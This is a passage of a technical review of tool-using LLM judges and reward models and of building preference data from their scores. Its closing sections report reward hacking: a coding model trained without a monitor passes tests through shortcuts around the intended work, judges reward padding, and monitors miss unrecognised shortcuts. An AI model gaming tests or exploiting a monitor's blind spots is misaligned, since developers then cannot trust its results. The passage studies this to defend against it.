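The judge writes some reasoning r₁ and a program c₁, and a sandbox runs the program and returns its output o₁. The judge reads all of this before it writes r₂ and c₂, and the loop continues until it gives a verdict:

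r₁, c₁, o₁, r₂, c₂, o₂, …, verdict

Unlike the Evaluation Agent, TIR-Judge can write a second program based on what the first one returned. If a program crashes, the judge receives only the last line of the error message.

The training set has 26,361 examples. About 8,000 concern mathematics, 6,500 code, 4,000 helpfulness, 3,600 general reasoning, 3,300 checkable instructions and 1,000 safety. For many of the mathematics, reasoning and instruction examples, the researchers sampled answers from several open models and labelled them by comparing them with a known solution or running a checking program. People labelled the helpfulness and safety pairs.

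The reward for one attempt is

R = R_c × (0.1 + 0.9 · I[R_t = 1 and R_f = 1])

- R_c is 1 if the verdict matches the label and 0 if it doesn't. When the judge scores answers separately, the better answer must get the higher score.
- R_t is 1 if every program ran without an error and the judge ran no more than three.
- R_f is 1 if the output follows the required format. On safety and helpfulness prompts, the judge must also have left the tool alone.
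- I[…] is 1 if the condition in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise.

A wrong verdict earns 0, a right verdict with a fault in the code or format earns 0.1, and a right verdict without such a fault earns 1. The judge makes eight attempts at each example, and the training algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward from each attempt's reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation. If four attempts earn 1, one earns 0.1 and three earn 0, these rewards become about +1.0, −0.84 and −1.05. Training makes attempts with positive values more likely and the others less likely, so it discourages a right verdict with a crashed program almost as strongly as a wrong verdict.

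The same reward calculation trains the judge not to run code on safety and chat prompts. A judge that correctly prefers a refusal gets a reward of 1, but only 0.1 if it first runs code to count the refusal's words. This should prevent some of the misrouting that hurt the Evaluation Agent. But the penalty depends on the prompt's category, not on whether the tool would help. It would also apply to a helpfulness prompt with a word limit, even though a program counts words better than the judge does.

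The formula gives no reward for using Python. A judge that runs no code seems to satisfy R_t automatically, so on a mathematics problem the tool is worth calling only if it makes a correct verdict more likely.

### Rounds of practice and filtering

The TIR-Judge researchers trained two versions. TIR-Judge-Distill first imitates about 10,000 successful attempts by Gemini 2.5 Flash and then goes through reinforcement learning. TIR-Judge-Zero has no teacher and is trained in rounds:

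1. Reinforcement learning turns the original model into a first judge.
2. That judge makes four attempts at each example, and the system discards those with a wrong verdict, a broken format or a code error.
3. For each prompt, the system keeps one of the remaining attempts, preferring the shortest or the one with the fewest tool calls.
4. The system fine-tunes the original model on these attempts and runs reinforcement learning again. Steps 2 to 4 can then repeat.

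The first round of reinforcement learning brought large gains, and two further cycles added more. Filtering and fine-tuning without reinforcement learning helped only modestly. Training the 8-billion-parameter judge cost about $690 without a teacher and $340 with one, so small research groups can afford the method.

The filter checks whether the verdict is correct but not how the judge reached it. A judge that guesses at random between two answers gets at least one of four attempts right 94% of the time, so the training set can include lucky guesses. It can also include correct verdicts that the judge based on style. Preferring short attempts could make this worse, because a guess is shorter than a careful check.

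### How much training adds

In the earlier comparisons of two answers (pairwise), a code tool gave the untrained Qwen3-8B mixed results. When the model scored each answer separately (pointwise), its scores fell with the tool on every benchmark below. The table gives percent agreement, first for pointwise and then for pairwise judging. PPE Correctness averages five sets of questions with checkable answers, including IFEval.

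| Benchmark | Qwen3-8B, no tool | Qwen3-8B with code, untrained | TIR-Judge-Distill 8B | TIR-Judge-Zero 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPE Correctness | 61.1 / 65.5 | 56.7 / 65.7 | 71.0 / 73.0 | 70.3 / 75.7 |
| IFEval | 57.4 / 58.4 | 34.0 / 60.8 | 83.0 / 85.7 | 77.8 / 80.8 |
| IFBench | 55.9 / 61.3 | 27.1 / 52.5 | 68.4 / 74.3 | 66.8 / 68.9 |
| CodeJudgeBench | 54.9 / 60.8 | 45.9 / 54.9 | 61.9 / 70.0 | 60.8 / 69.3 |
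| RM-Bench | 69.3 / 77.9 | 67.9 / 77.3 | 76.7 / 82.2 | 76.3 / 83.7 |
| JudgeBench | 64.9 / 67.5 | 59.4 / 65.9 | 68.2 / 72.6 | 67.5 / 72.0 |

When the untrained Qwen3-8B got the tool, its pointwise IFEval score fell from 57.4% to 34.0%, while its pairwise average on PPE Correctness hardly changed. The 34.0% is odd because ties earn half credit in the pointwise test, so random scores would give about 50%. Missing verdicts may be part of the explanation. The paper reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes made too many tool calls and never finished its judgment, and Qwen3-8B may have done the same.

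Training raised the pointwise IFEval score to 77.8% without a teacher and 83.0% with one. The judges also learned to write cleaner code, with the rate of syntax errors falling from 4.95% for the untrained model to 1.20% for TIR-Judge-Zero.

Some of the improvement must come from the training rather than the tool. On RM-Bench's safety pairs, where the training reward discourages the judge from using code, TIR-Judge-Zero scored 93.9%, compared with 88.6% for Qwen3-8B without tools. Its gains over the same baseline were 9.0 points on mathematics, 7.4 on code and 1.5 on chat.

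The researchers separated the effect of the tool from that of the training by training another judge on the same data with code execution switched off. The judge with tools was consistently more accurate on reasoning and checkable instructions, which is the paper's clearest evidence that the tool improves accuracy beyond what training alone achieves. The text-only judge did slightly better on RM-Bench's chat and safety pairs. This suggests that learning to use Python slightly reduces accuracy on prompts where Python doesn't help.

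Larger text-only judges can reach the same accuracy. RM-R1, a judge with 32 billion parameters that reasons without tools, scored 75.6% on PPE Correctness, compared with 75.7% for TIR-Judge-Zero. RRM, another text-only judge of that size, scored 76.3% on CodeJudgeBench, well above both TIR-Judges. These models had different training data, so the comparison shows only that using a tool is one of several ways to reach this accuracy.

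On RewardBench 2, where the judge picks the best of several answers, TIR-Judge-Zero scored higher than Claude Opus 4 on mathematics (84.1% to 74.9%) but lower on factual questions (64.8% to 82.7%). The 8-billion-parameter judge stores fewer facts than Claude Opus 4, and running Python doesn't supply the missing ones.

The need for special training may also shrink as general models improve. GPT-4o did not improve notably with tools without extra instructions, but with tools and no extra training, the later Gemini 2.5 Flash gained 3.2 points on the pairwise version of PPE Correctness and 5.2 on the pointwise version. Current models are much better at using tools than either of these models.

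### OpenRM, a judge that learns to search

OpenRM, from *OpenReward*, applies a similar approach to judging long factual answers. It is a trained version of Qwen2.5-7B that can search arXiv papers and a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. OpenRM reads a question and two answers, writes a search query, reads the results, then either searches again or gives its verdict.

The reward is

R = R_EM + sign(R_EM) · λ · R_tool

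R_EM and the sign term are both 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one. R_tool is 1 for choosing an appropriate tool, and λ is 0.5. The reward is therefore 1.5 for a right verdict with an appropriate tool, 1 for a right verdict without one, and 0 for a wrong verdict.

The researchers tested changes to this formula. When they rewarded only the verdict, the judge stopped searching and guessed from the text, and its accuracy fell noticeably. When they rewarded tool use even after a wrong verdict, the judge searched far too much. Raising λ to 1 made little difference. Agreement was 86.9%, compared with 89.6% for the standard version in the same tests.

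TIR-Judge learned to run code without any such bonus. This may be because a program often shows conclusively which answer in an IFEval or mathematics pair is better, so the judge quickly benefits from running one, while a search result may only make one answer look somewhat more likely to be correct.

To make the 27,000 training pairs, the researchers gave a language model a document and asked it to write a question the document could answer. The model then answered the question twice, once with the document and once without. The answer written with the document counts as the better one. The researchers built three test sets in the same way, with questions about general knowledge, science and medicine. The table gives percent agreement on these sets.

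| Judge | General | Science | Medicine | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no tools | 70.0 | 48.2 | 44.0 | 54.1 |
| GPT-4o with search | 76.4 | 58.6 | 53.4 | 62.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, no tools | 74.6 | 49.2 | 51.1 | 58.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 with search | 75.6 | 56.1 | 58.0 | 63.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.1, no tools | 75.0 | 46.0 | 33.0 | 51.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 with search | 77.0 | 48.0 | 34.0 | 53.0 |
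| RM-R1 7B, trained on the same pairs, no tools | 66.0 | 73.0 | 65.0 | 68.0 |
| OpenRM | 93.0 | 90.0 | 91.0 | 91.3 |

OpenRM's lead is very large, but these labels are based on whether each answer was written with the document, and an answer written without it isn't always worse. DeepSeek V3.1 chose the answer written without the document in two-thirds of the 1,000 medical pairs. It may be biased towards such answers, or many of them may be just as good.

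The way the pairs were made may also leave clues about which answer is better. In the one test pair that the paper prints in full, one answer opens with a disclaimer that the provided information doesn't cover the topic and that the model will rely on its own knowledge. A judge could learn to reject that answer without checking any facts. OpenRM's score of 91.0% on medicine adds to this suspicion, because it could search only arXiv and an old copy of Wikipedia.

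RM-R1 trained on the same pairs and could have learned the same clues, but it reached only 68.0%, which suggests that the clues don't explain all of OpenRM's lead. Its training method differs from OpenRM's, though, so search may not account for the whole gap. Three volunteers also rated judgments on 150 pairs from all five test sets, on a scale from 1 to 3. For factual accuracy, they gave 2.83 to OpenRM, 2.47 to DeepSeek V3.1 and 1.73 to RM-R1. OpenRM is probably a better judge of long factual answers than its small rivals, but by less than the table suggests.

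OpenRM's advantage almost disappears on outside benchmarks. It scored 79.4% on PandaLM, a set of human preferences between short answers, and 77.7% on RewardBench. The 7-billion-parameter RRM scored 77.7% and 78.5%, though it was trained on about 15 times as much data. The figures for RM-R1 are harder to trust. *OpenReward* reports 68.3% on RewardBench for the 7-billion-parameter RM-R1, while the TIR-Judge paper reports 85.2% for what appears to be the same model. The two groups must have run the test differently, and the higher figure would put RM-R1 well ahead of OpenRM.

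OpenRM has also served to select training data, and the models trained on its selections are a matter for the next section.

### A 2026 successor for mathematics

The closest successor from 2026 is *AgentV-RL* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026), which trained a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters to check solutions to mathematics problems in two directions. The model runs Python when it needs a calculation. The forward check tests whether each step follows from the one before. The backward check starts from the final answer and tests whether it meets every condition in the problem.

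The backward check could catch mistakes that a calculator misses. In the lemon-tree problem described earlier, the arithmetic behind the wrong answer of 12 years is correct, so a forward check might pass the solution. A backward check would test whether the owner has earned any money after 12 years, and the answer is no.

To build the training data, the researchers had a language model examine solutions in both directions and kept only the examinations that reached the right verdict. They trained their model to imitate 15,000 of these, then used reinforcement learning on 50,000 more solutions, with a reward of +1 for a right verdict and −1 for a wrong one. The reward had no term for tool use.

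Zhang and colleagues tested the model by having it pick one of 128 solutions to each problem. The table gives the percentage of problems for which it picked a correct solution.

| Verifier | MATH500 | GSM8K | Gaokao 2023 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM, 70B reward model | 55.4 | 91.5 | 44.4 | 40.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, 7B, scores each step | 70.2 | 95.4 | 54.3 | 46.7 |
| Qwen3-4B reasoning in text | 72.4 | 92.2 | 51.9 | 36.7 |
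| AgentV-RL, 4B | 79.0 | 93.3 | 57.4 | 53.3 |

The paper's headline result is an improvement of 25.2 points over ordinary reward models. The 6.6-point gain on MATH500 over the same base model reasoning in text is a fairer measure of the combined effect of the tools, the two-way check and the training. On GSM8K, the easiest set, the model that scores each step did better than the tool-using judge. The judge leads that model by 6.6 points on AIME 2024, but this is a difference of only two problems because the set has 30.

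### Accuracy training and bias

These papers contain little evidence about bias. TIR-Judge was given each pair in a single random order, which keeps position bias from favouring either answer on average but doesn't measure it. The paper reports overall RM-Bench scores but not the gap between normal and hard pairs, which would have given some indication of style bias. It mentions steps against stylistic quirks in the data but reports no test of whether they worked.

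*OpenReward* gives an example with two answers about foreign influences on Romanian culture, one a numbered list and the other continuous prose. RM-R1 chose the list and praised its structure. OpenRM searched Wikipedia and chose the prose, which matched the label. But the search returned only general support for the prose answer, and OpenRM's stated reason for choosing it was that it was more detailed. A judge that rewards detail instead of lists may still be biased. OpenRM's prompt also tells it to ignore order, length and writing style, so even a measured fall in bias might come from the prompt rather than from the search.

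Rewarding accuracy can strengthen a judge's bias. Suppose a judge can decide 60% of its training pairs correctly on substance and picks the longer answer 80% of the time on the rest, where the longer answer is labelled better in 60% of pairs. The judge is then right on 56% of the pairs it can't decide on substance, and on 82% of all pairs. Always picking the longer answer would make it right on 60% of those undecided pairs, so reinforcement learning pushes it towards doing that. If training also teaches the judge to decide 90% of pairs correctly with a tool, its overall accuracy rises to 96%. But when two answers are equally good, it now picks the longer one every time instead of 80% of the time.

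Developers can remove this incentive by balancing the training pairs so that the longer answer is the better one half the time. Balancing stops the reward from strengthening the bias but doesn't undo any bias the judge already has. They can go further with position bias by rewarding the judge only when it reaches the right verdict in both orders. Themis and AgentV-RL avoid position bias by scoring each answer separately, but TIR-Judge-Zero's lower pointwise scores suggest that this can reduce accuracy.

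You et al. compared five tool-using and multi-agent judges on three shared benchmarks, found uneven gains, and called for tests designed for judges that gather evidence. To show how tool training affects bias, such a test would need quality-matched pairs and three versions of one judge: untrained, trained without tools, and trained with them. The TIR-Judge paper already compares the accuracy of three such versions, so the main thing missing is the pairs.

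## Turning tool-checked scores into training data

To train a model on a judge's scores, a developer usually turns them into preference pairs. Even when the scores are better, the way the developer chooses the pairs can bring a bias back into the dataset.

### From scores to pairs

A developer with a judge and some tools can build the pairs in six steps:

1. Sample several answers to each prompt, preferably from the model that will train on the pairs.
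2. Score every answer with the judge and with each suitable tool. Keep the separate scores as well as the total.
3. Pair the answer with the highest total with the one with the lowest. Skip the prompt if the totals are nearly equal.
4. If a tool and the judge conflict, decide whether to keep the pair, give it less weight or drop it.
5. Store the evidence with the pair: the search passages and their date, the checking code and its output, and the version of every model and tool.
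6. Have people check a random sample of pairs before training starts.

Peng and colleagues followed roughly the first three steps with RewardAgent, which adds the results of checks to a reward model's score. They sampled eight answers per prompt and paired the best with the worst, without requiring a minimum difference between their scores. RewardAgent's factuality check compares two answers at a time, and they don't explain how they used it to score eight. Comparing every pair would take 28 checks per prompt.

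Step 5 saves money later. Huang and colleagues point out that revising one criterion for an ordinary LLM judge means running the judge on the whole dataset again. If a developer has kept the separate scores and finds a bug in a word counter, they only need to rerun the counter and recompute the totals.

For step 6, a sample of 200 pairs gives a rough estimate of the error rate. If 16 labels are wrong, the estimate is 8%, with a 95% interval from about 5% to 13%. The auditors should also take a separate sample of pairs where the tool and judge disagree, since a random sample may contain few of them. They should choose the better answer before they see the tool's report, or they may defer to it.

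Auditors need to check individual pairs because a judge can rank models well and still label pairs badly. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026), a study of rewards for coding models, tested judges that scored web pages from their code and screenshots. The judges ranked eight models much as people did, with rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.91, but agreed with people on only 34% to 41% of 15,698 head-to-head comparisons. Ties probably explain some of the disagreement, but the judges' verdicts would still make poor preference labels.

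### Four answers to one prompt

Suppose a user asks, "In no more than 60 words, what is the Rosetta Stone, and when was it found?" The model gives four answers, and for each answer the developer adds up three scores, each from 0 to 1. The scores in this example are invented.

| Answer | Judge | Word limit | Share of claims supported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: polished, with headings, 95 words | 0.9 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.9 |
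| B: plain and correct, 52 words | 0.6 | 1 | 1.0 | 2.6 |
| C: polished, 58 words, gives the year as 1822 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.75 | 2.55 |
| D: correct but clumsy, 45 words | 0.4 | 1 | 1.0 | 2.4 |

Pairing the best and worst answers by the judge's scores alone puts A over D, which would teach the model to ignore the word limit. Using the totals instead puts B over A, which teaches it to respect the limit.

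C comes a close second although it gets half of the question wrong. The stone was found in 1799, and 1822 is the year Champollion announced that he had deciphered it. The fact score weights every claim equally, so this mistake lowers it no more than an error in a side remark would.

The developer could also pair B with each of the other answers. The judge would have preferred A to B, but A fails the word count, which is nearly always right, so the developer can safely label B as better. The judge would also have preferred C to B, and here the developer should check the stored evidence. A passage that dates the discovery to 1799 is enough to overrule the judge, but a search that only failed to confirm 1822 is a weak reason to do so. B and D pass both checks, so the judge's preference still determines the label for that pair.

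### Dropping conflicts can keep the bias

A cautious developer might drop every pair on which the tool and the judge conflict. The remaining labels would be more accurate, but they would all be the judge's original labels, with none corrected by the tool.

Suppose the longer answer is better in half of the pairs. The judge favours length, so it is right 90% of the time when the better answer is longer and 50% of the time when it is shorter. A tool is right 85% of the time in both cases, and its errors are independent of the judge's.

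| Labels | Pairs kept | Correct labels | Pairs in which the longer answer wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's, all pairs | 100% | 70% | 70% |
| Tool's, all pairs | 100% | 85% | 50% |
| Pairs on which both agree | 64% | 93% | 66% |

Dropping the conflicts gives the most accurate labels, but the longer answer still wins almost as often as with the judge alone. A model trained on these pairs would learn to favor length. The developer can correct this by balancing the remaining pairs so that the longer answer wins about as often as in the hand-checked sample.

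Another option is to keep the conflicting pairs and make the training less confident about them. Let m be the margin by which DPO currently favours the labelled answer, and q the probability that the label is right. The usual loss is −ln σ(m), which always rewards a larger margin. The developer can replace it with

loss = −q · ln σ(m) − (1 − q) · ln σ(−m)

The slope of this loss is σ(m) − q, so training widens the margin only until σ(m) equals q. In the example, q is 0.93 when the tool and judge agree and 0.71 when the tool overrules the judge. With these weights, the longer answer wins about 54% of the time. The audit in step 6 can supply the values of q.

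Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, filtered public preference data by checking for agreement between several sources. They kept a pair if its original label matched a reward model trained only on human-checked data and also matched either LLM judges or their best current reward model. About 5 million pairs passed this test without any new labelling.

The rejected pairs were useful too. The main 8-billion-parameter model trained on 26 million curated pairs and averaged 85.8 on seven benchmarks. A second version, which also trained on rejected pairs with their labels reversed, averaged 88.6. When several independent sources contradict a label, their disagreement is evidence for the opposite label, and dropping the pair discards that evidence.

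### A model trained on RewardAgent's labels

Peng and colleagues ran the most direct test of tool-checked labels. They used DPO to train Zephyr 7B, a small model with no previous preference training, on two kinds of data. One was UltraFeedback, a public dataset with four answers per prompt from various models. The other was on-policy data, with eight of Zephyr's own answers to each of 20,000 UltraFeedback prompts. The comparison labels came from ArmoRM, the reward model inside RewardAgent.

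| Labels | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA | IFEval | CELLO | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before DPO) | 58.9 | 28.8 | 54.8 | 39.5 | 43.3 | 51.5 | 5.2 |
| UltraFeedback, GPT-4 | 58.7 | 29.3 | 54.0 | 42.0 | 56.8 | 62.0 | 6.0 |
| UltraFeedback, ArmoRM | 58.1 | 29.9 | 52.5 | 45.0 | 58.6 | 60.8 | 6.0 |
| UltraFeedback, RewardAgent | 59.1 | 30.5 | 55.1 | 44.1 | 59.4 | 60.1 | 5.8 |
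| On-policy, ArmoRM | 58.4 | 30.4 | 51.6 | 44.4 | 52.7 | 58.1 | 6.0 |
| On-policy, RewardAgent | 59.5 | 31.3 | 55.3 | 48.5 | 58.2 | 65.7 | 6.1 |

The first four benchmarks test knowledge, IFEval and CELLO test instruction following, and MT-Bench scores conversation out of 10.

With on-policy data, RewardAgent's labels beat ArmoRM's on all seven benchmarks. On TriviaQA, which tests factual questions, the model scored 55.3 with RewardAgent's labels and 51.6 with ArmoRM's. The untrained model had scored 54.8, so RewardAgent's advantage came mostly from avoiding the loss that ArmoRM's labels caused. On IFEval, RewardAgent's labels gave 58.2, a real improvement on the untrained model's 43.3. ArmoRM's 52.7 is a weak baseline for that result, however, because its labels gave 58.6 on UltraFeedback data.

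On UltraFeedback data, RewardAgent's labels gave better scores than ArmoRM's on four benchmarks and worse scores on TruthfulQA, CELLO and MT-Bench. On the same data, they also did worse than GPT-4's labels on CELLO and MT-Bench, although the paper concludes that they consistently beat GPT-4's.

Web search probably contributed nothing here, because the factuality check relies on the model's own knowledge by default. Peng and colleagues also used the Llama version of RewardAgent, whose router often chose the wrong checks, so a better version might have produced larger gains. The training experiment also lacks an important control, a model trained on ArmoRM's score plus a plain score from the same Llama model. Without it, the gains could be due to adding a second model's score rather than to checking the answers.

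The labels made the model more accurate, but the paper doesn't report the length or formatting of the trained models' answers, so we can't tell whether the labels also reduced padding.

### Reward models trained on program labels

Huang and colleagues tested labels from PAJAMA, which scores answers using programs that don't call a language model. They took 20,000 pairs from each of two datasets and trained one reward model on PAJAMA's labels and another on GPT-4's. The last column combines the four adversarial LLMBar sets in RewardBench, which total 319 pairs in which the worse answer is superficially appealing. The combined figures are calculated from the published percentages.

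| Dataset and labels | Labelling cost | Agreement on the dataset's own test pairs | RewardBench average | Adversarial LLMBar pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prometheus, GPT-4 | $363.97 | 97.2 | 52.2 | 36.4 |
| Prometheus, PAJAMA | $7.21 | 92.2 | 55.8 | 22.6 |
| JudgeLM, GPT-4 | $296.37 | 90.2 | 57.5 | 34.2 |
| JudgeLM, PAJAMA | $6.49 | 82.8 | 61.6 | 42.9 |

Reward models trained on PAJAMA's labels scored 3.6 and 4.1 points higher on RewardBench than those trained on GPT-4's labels, but lower on each dataset's own test pairs. GPT-4 had labelled those test pairs, which favours the models trained on its labels. All four RewardBench averages are poor, given that guessing yields about 50%.

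The gain on JudgeLM may not mean that the reward model judges better. Nearly half of it comes from one set of mathematics pairs, where the score rose from 83.0% to 97.5%. The same model scored 48% on code, no better than guessing. PAJAMA's programs cannot check a proof, so the reward model may have learned to recognise a difference in style between the right and wrong solutions.

The adversarial pairs are the closest thing to a test of bias in this study. PAJAMA's labels made the reward model much more likely to wrongly favor superficially appealing responses on Prometheus, but less likely to do so on JudgeLM. The same labelling method can therefore raise or lower a bias depending on the data, so a developer would have to test each new dataset.

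The saving is also smaller than it looks because the comparison is with GPT-4, an old and expensive judge. PAJAMA has a one-time cost for its 80 programs, so it becomes cheaper than GPT-4 after about 400 pairs. But at the price given in the first section, the small decision model JEV would label 20,000 pairs for about 80 cents.

### Search, equipped annotators and a null result

*OpenReward* used OpenRM, the judge trained to search Wikipedia and arXiv, to pick better and worse answers from UltraFeedback, then trained two Qwen2.5 models on these pairs with DPO. For comparison, it also used RM-R1, a judge without tools, to choose pairs.

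| Model and source of pairs | TruthfulQA | MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, before DPO | 32.2 | 38.2 | 42.3 | 37.6 |
| 3B, RM-R1 | 32.1 | 38.2 | 43.7 | 38.0 |
| 3B, OpenRM | 34.0 | 38.6 | 44.6 | 39.0 |
| 7B, before DPO | 39.0 | 48.6 | 50.2 | 45.9 |
| 7B, RM-R1 | 41.0 | 48.8 | 51.5 | 47.1 |
| 7B, OpenRM | 43.3 | 50.6 | 50.1 | 48.0 |

OpenRM's pairs led to averages about one point higher than RM-R1's. The larger model did not improve on TriviaQA, although a judge that searches Wikipedia should help most with factual questions. OpenRM agreed with UltraFeedback's original labels 75.2% of the time, compared with 68.9% for RM-R1. GPT-4 wrote those labels, although the paper presents the higher agreement as closer alignment with human preferences.

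Tools seem to help human annotators more. Liu and colleagues had the same people label three similar sets of pairs under different conditions and trained a reward model on each. Labels based only on the conversation and the two answers added 0.4 points, labels made with notes on what a good answer needed added 1.1, and labels made under the full protocol added 3.2, each compared with a starting average of 71.0. The full protocol required annotators to use a search engine for factual claims and ask a language model to run code, and it allowed them to consult strong language models.

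The three sets differed by up to 0.6 points before the experiment, so the gap between 0.4 and 1.1 may be due to chance, but 3.2 exceeds both by much more than that. The full protocol also included detailed guidelines for each kind of task, which may explain part of the gain. In a separate comparison, filtering by language models without human examples added only 0.1 points.

Reward models trained on this data make far fewer mistakes when style favours the wrong answer. On RM-Bench, the gap between normal and hard pairs was 24.9 points for the group's earlier 8-billion-parameter model and 8.5 for its successor. On the log-odds scale, however, the gap is almost the same for both, at 1.08 and 1.09, so style seems to influence the successor as strongly as it did the earlier model. The log-odds gap fell to 0.78 for the version that also learned from reversed labels. Language models and reward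 models supplied most of these labels, so the annotators' tools account for only part of the improvement.

Kovrigin, Eliseeva and colleagues (2025), in *PIPer*, found no benefit from giving a judge tools. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write scripts that install a software project and everything it depends on. Running every script in an isolated container would have been expensive, so GPT-4.1 predicted whether the script would crash and how many packages would be missing. The reward was

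- −1 if the answer contained no script
- 0 if the judge predicted a crash
- 1 − n/100 otherwise, but never below 0, where n is the predicted number of missing imports

Reinforcement learning with this reward alone raised the number of projects the model set up correctly from 2.6 to 11.8 out of 329. The researchers then replaced the judge with an agent that could explore the project's files, but the trained model did not noticeably improve, though they give no figures for this comparison. This is probably because the tools were for exploring the project, and the judge still lacked evidence of what happens when the script runs.

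### Labels drift towards what tools can check

A tool adds information about only some qualities of an answer. In the Rosetta Stone example, two of the three scores concern qualities a tool can check, and only the judge's score reflects whether the answer is pleasant to read. Pairing the answers with the highest and lowest totals makes this imbalance worse, because the two tend to differ most on whichever score varies most, which is often a pass-or-fail check.

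Training data can drift toward what tools can check even before any scoring. When Huang and colleagues chose criteria for PAJAMA's programs, they kept only those they could express as code. Their list includes word overlap with the question, sentence length and the density of names and numbers, but not humour, tact or whether the advice is wise. Dropping pairs that no tool can decide skews the prompts in the same way, because the dataset fills with arithmetic and trivia and loses requests for things like condolence letters.

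RewardAgent's results on UltraFeedback data look a little like this. Training on its labels instead of ArmoRM's raised scores on TriviaQA and IFEval, which resemble the two checks, and lowered them on the conversations in MT-Bench. This is weak evidence, because the MT-Bench score fell by only 0.2 points out of 10, and it rose slightly with on-policy data.

A factuality score can also teach a model to say less. Suppose an answer has six claims that are each 99% likely to be true and four that are each 75% likely. If the reward is the expected share of true claims, its value is 0.89. Leaving out the four doubtful claims raises the reward to 0.99, although this removes, on average, three true claims along with one false one. Rewarding the number of true claims would encourage the model to pad its answers.

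A better reward gives +1 for each true claim and −c for each false one. A claim that is true with probability p then adds p − c(1 − p) on average, so the model gains by including it only if

p > c / (1 + c)

With c = 4, the model should include claims that are more than 80% likely to be true. This scoring makes the trade-off explicit, but it still gives trivial facts the same weight as important ones. Peng and colleagues and *OpenReward* report accuracy on short questions rather than the number of claims the trained models make in longer answers, so we don't know whether those models became terser.

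Checklists can widen what the reward covers. For web pages, *The Verification Horizon* splits each task into about 26 items, of which 38% concern function, 19% content and 13% visual appearance, with the rest on layout, ease of use and technical quality. A judging system then works through a checklist in three steps:

1. A language model reads the page's structure and plans a full sequence of clicks, scrolls and key presses.
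2. A program carries out the plan in a real browser and records what happens.
3. A judge model compares the recording and the source code with the checklist.

The program provides evidence of whether a menu opens, and the judge model can still assess whether the page looks good. Developers still have to choose how much weight to give each item. If every item counted equally, function would matter almost three times as much as appearance.

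The Qwen Team used this system to filter training data. They sampled four pages for each prompt, selected the good ones and trained a model on them. Its score in a human evaluation rose from 78 to 84. The baseline was the same model before this training, so the result doesn't show how much better the browser-based judge was than a simpler filter.

### When a model learns the checker's mistakes

If only 1% of a model's programs are correct, and a checker passes 95% of correct programs and 5% of wrong ones, then only 16% of the programs that pass are correct, and training mostly rewards wrong programs. The harm classifier in the earlier example flagged mostly harmless answers for the same reason.

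Hard tasks are also more likely to be flawed. *The Verification Horizon* reports that the coding tasks a model never solved included a much larger share with unclear instructions or tests that didn't match the instructions. The researchers had an agent inspect each task and removed the flawed ones. Reinforcement learning on the filtered tasks gave better results on two of three coding benchmarks and similar results on the third.

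These errors exist before training begins. Training adds more, without any intent on the model's part, because a wrong answer that passes the check earns the same reward as a right one. If one kind of passing wrong answer is easier to produce, the model produces more of it. DPO on a fixed set of pairs limits the damage to mistakes already in the sampled answers. Reinforcement learning, or DPO with fresh samples in each round, gives the model repeated chances to find new ones.

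The Qwen Team measured this by training a coding model with and without a monitor that reviewed how the model reached each solution. The monitor reduced the reward when a solution used a shortcut around the intended work. The table gives the average percentage of tasks on three benchmarks.

| Training | Passed the tests | Passed without a flagged shortcut | Passed with a flagged shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
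| Without the monitor | 68.8 | 40.2 | 28.6 |
| With the monitor | 61.1 | 60.5 | 0.6 |

On the tests alone, the first model looks almost 8 points better, but it solved far fewer tasks properly. Its pass rate stayed high during training, while its share of proper solutions fell sharply towards the end.

The 0.6% figure is probably too low, because the researchers measured shortcuts with the same monitor they used to train the model to avoid them. A shortcut the monitor didn't recognise would count as a proper solution. They tried to limit this by regularly having another agent look for new kinds of shortcut and adding them to the monitor's list.

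Their experiment with web pages is the best evidence that a tool can keep a judge's bias out of the model it trains. They compared three judges as the reward for reinforcement learning. Two looked at static material such as screenshots and code, and the model trained with either one wrote longer and longer code, which raised its scores. The third operated the page in a browser, and with it the code length stayed stable and the model did better on test tasks. This judge also sees the source code, so it could have rewarded length too, but evidence of how the page behaved apparently made that less likely.

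The paper shows this result for only one kind of task, using training curves and no test on quality-matched pairs. Still, tracking output length during training takes almost no extra work, and the studies of RewardAgent, PAJAMA and OpenRM could have included something similar. A developer can also log formatting and the number of claims per answer, and keep one check out of training, such as a monthly human review. If the training reward keeps rising while the human scores stay flat, the model is probably learning the checker's mistakes.
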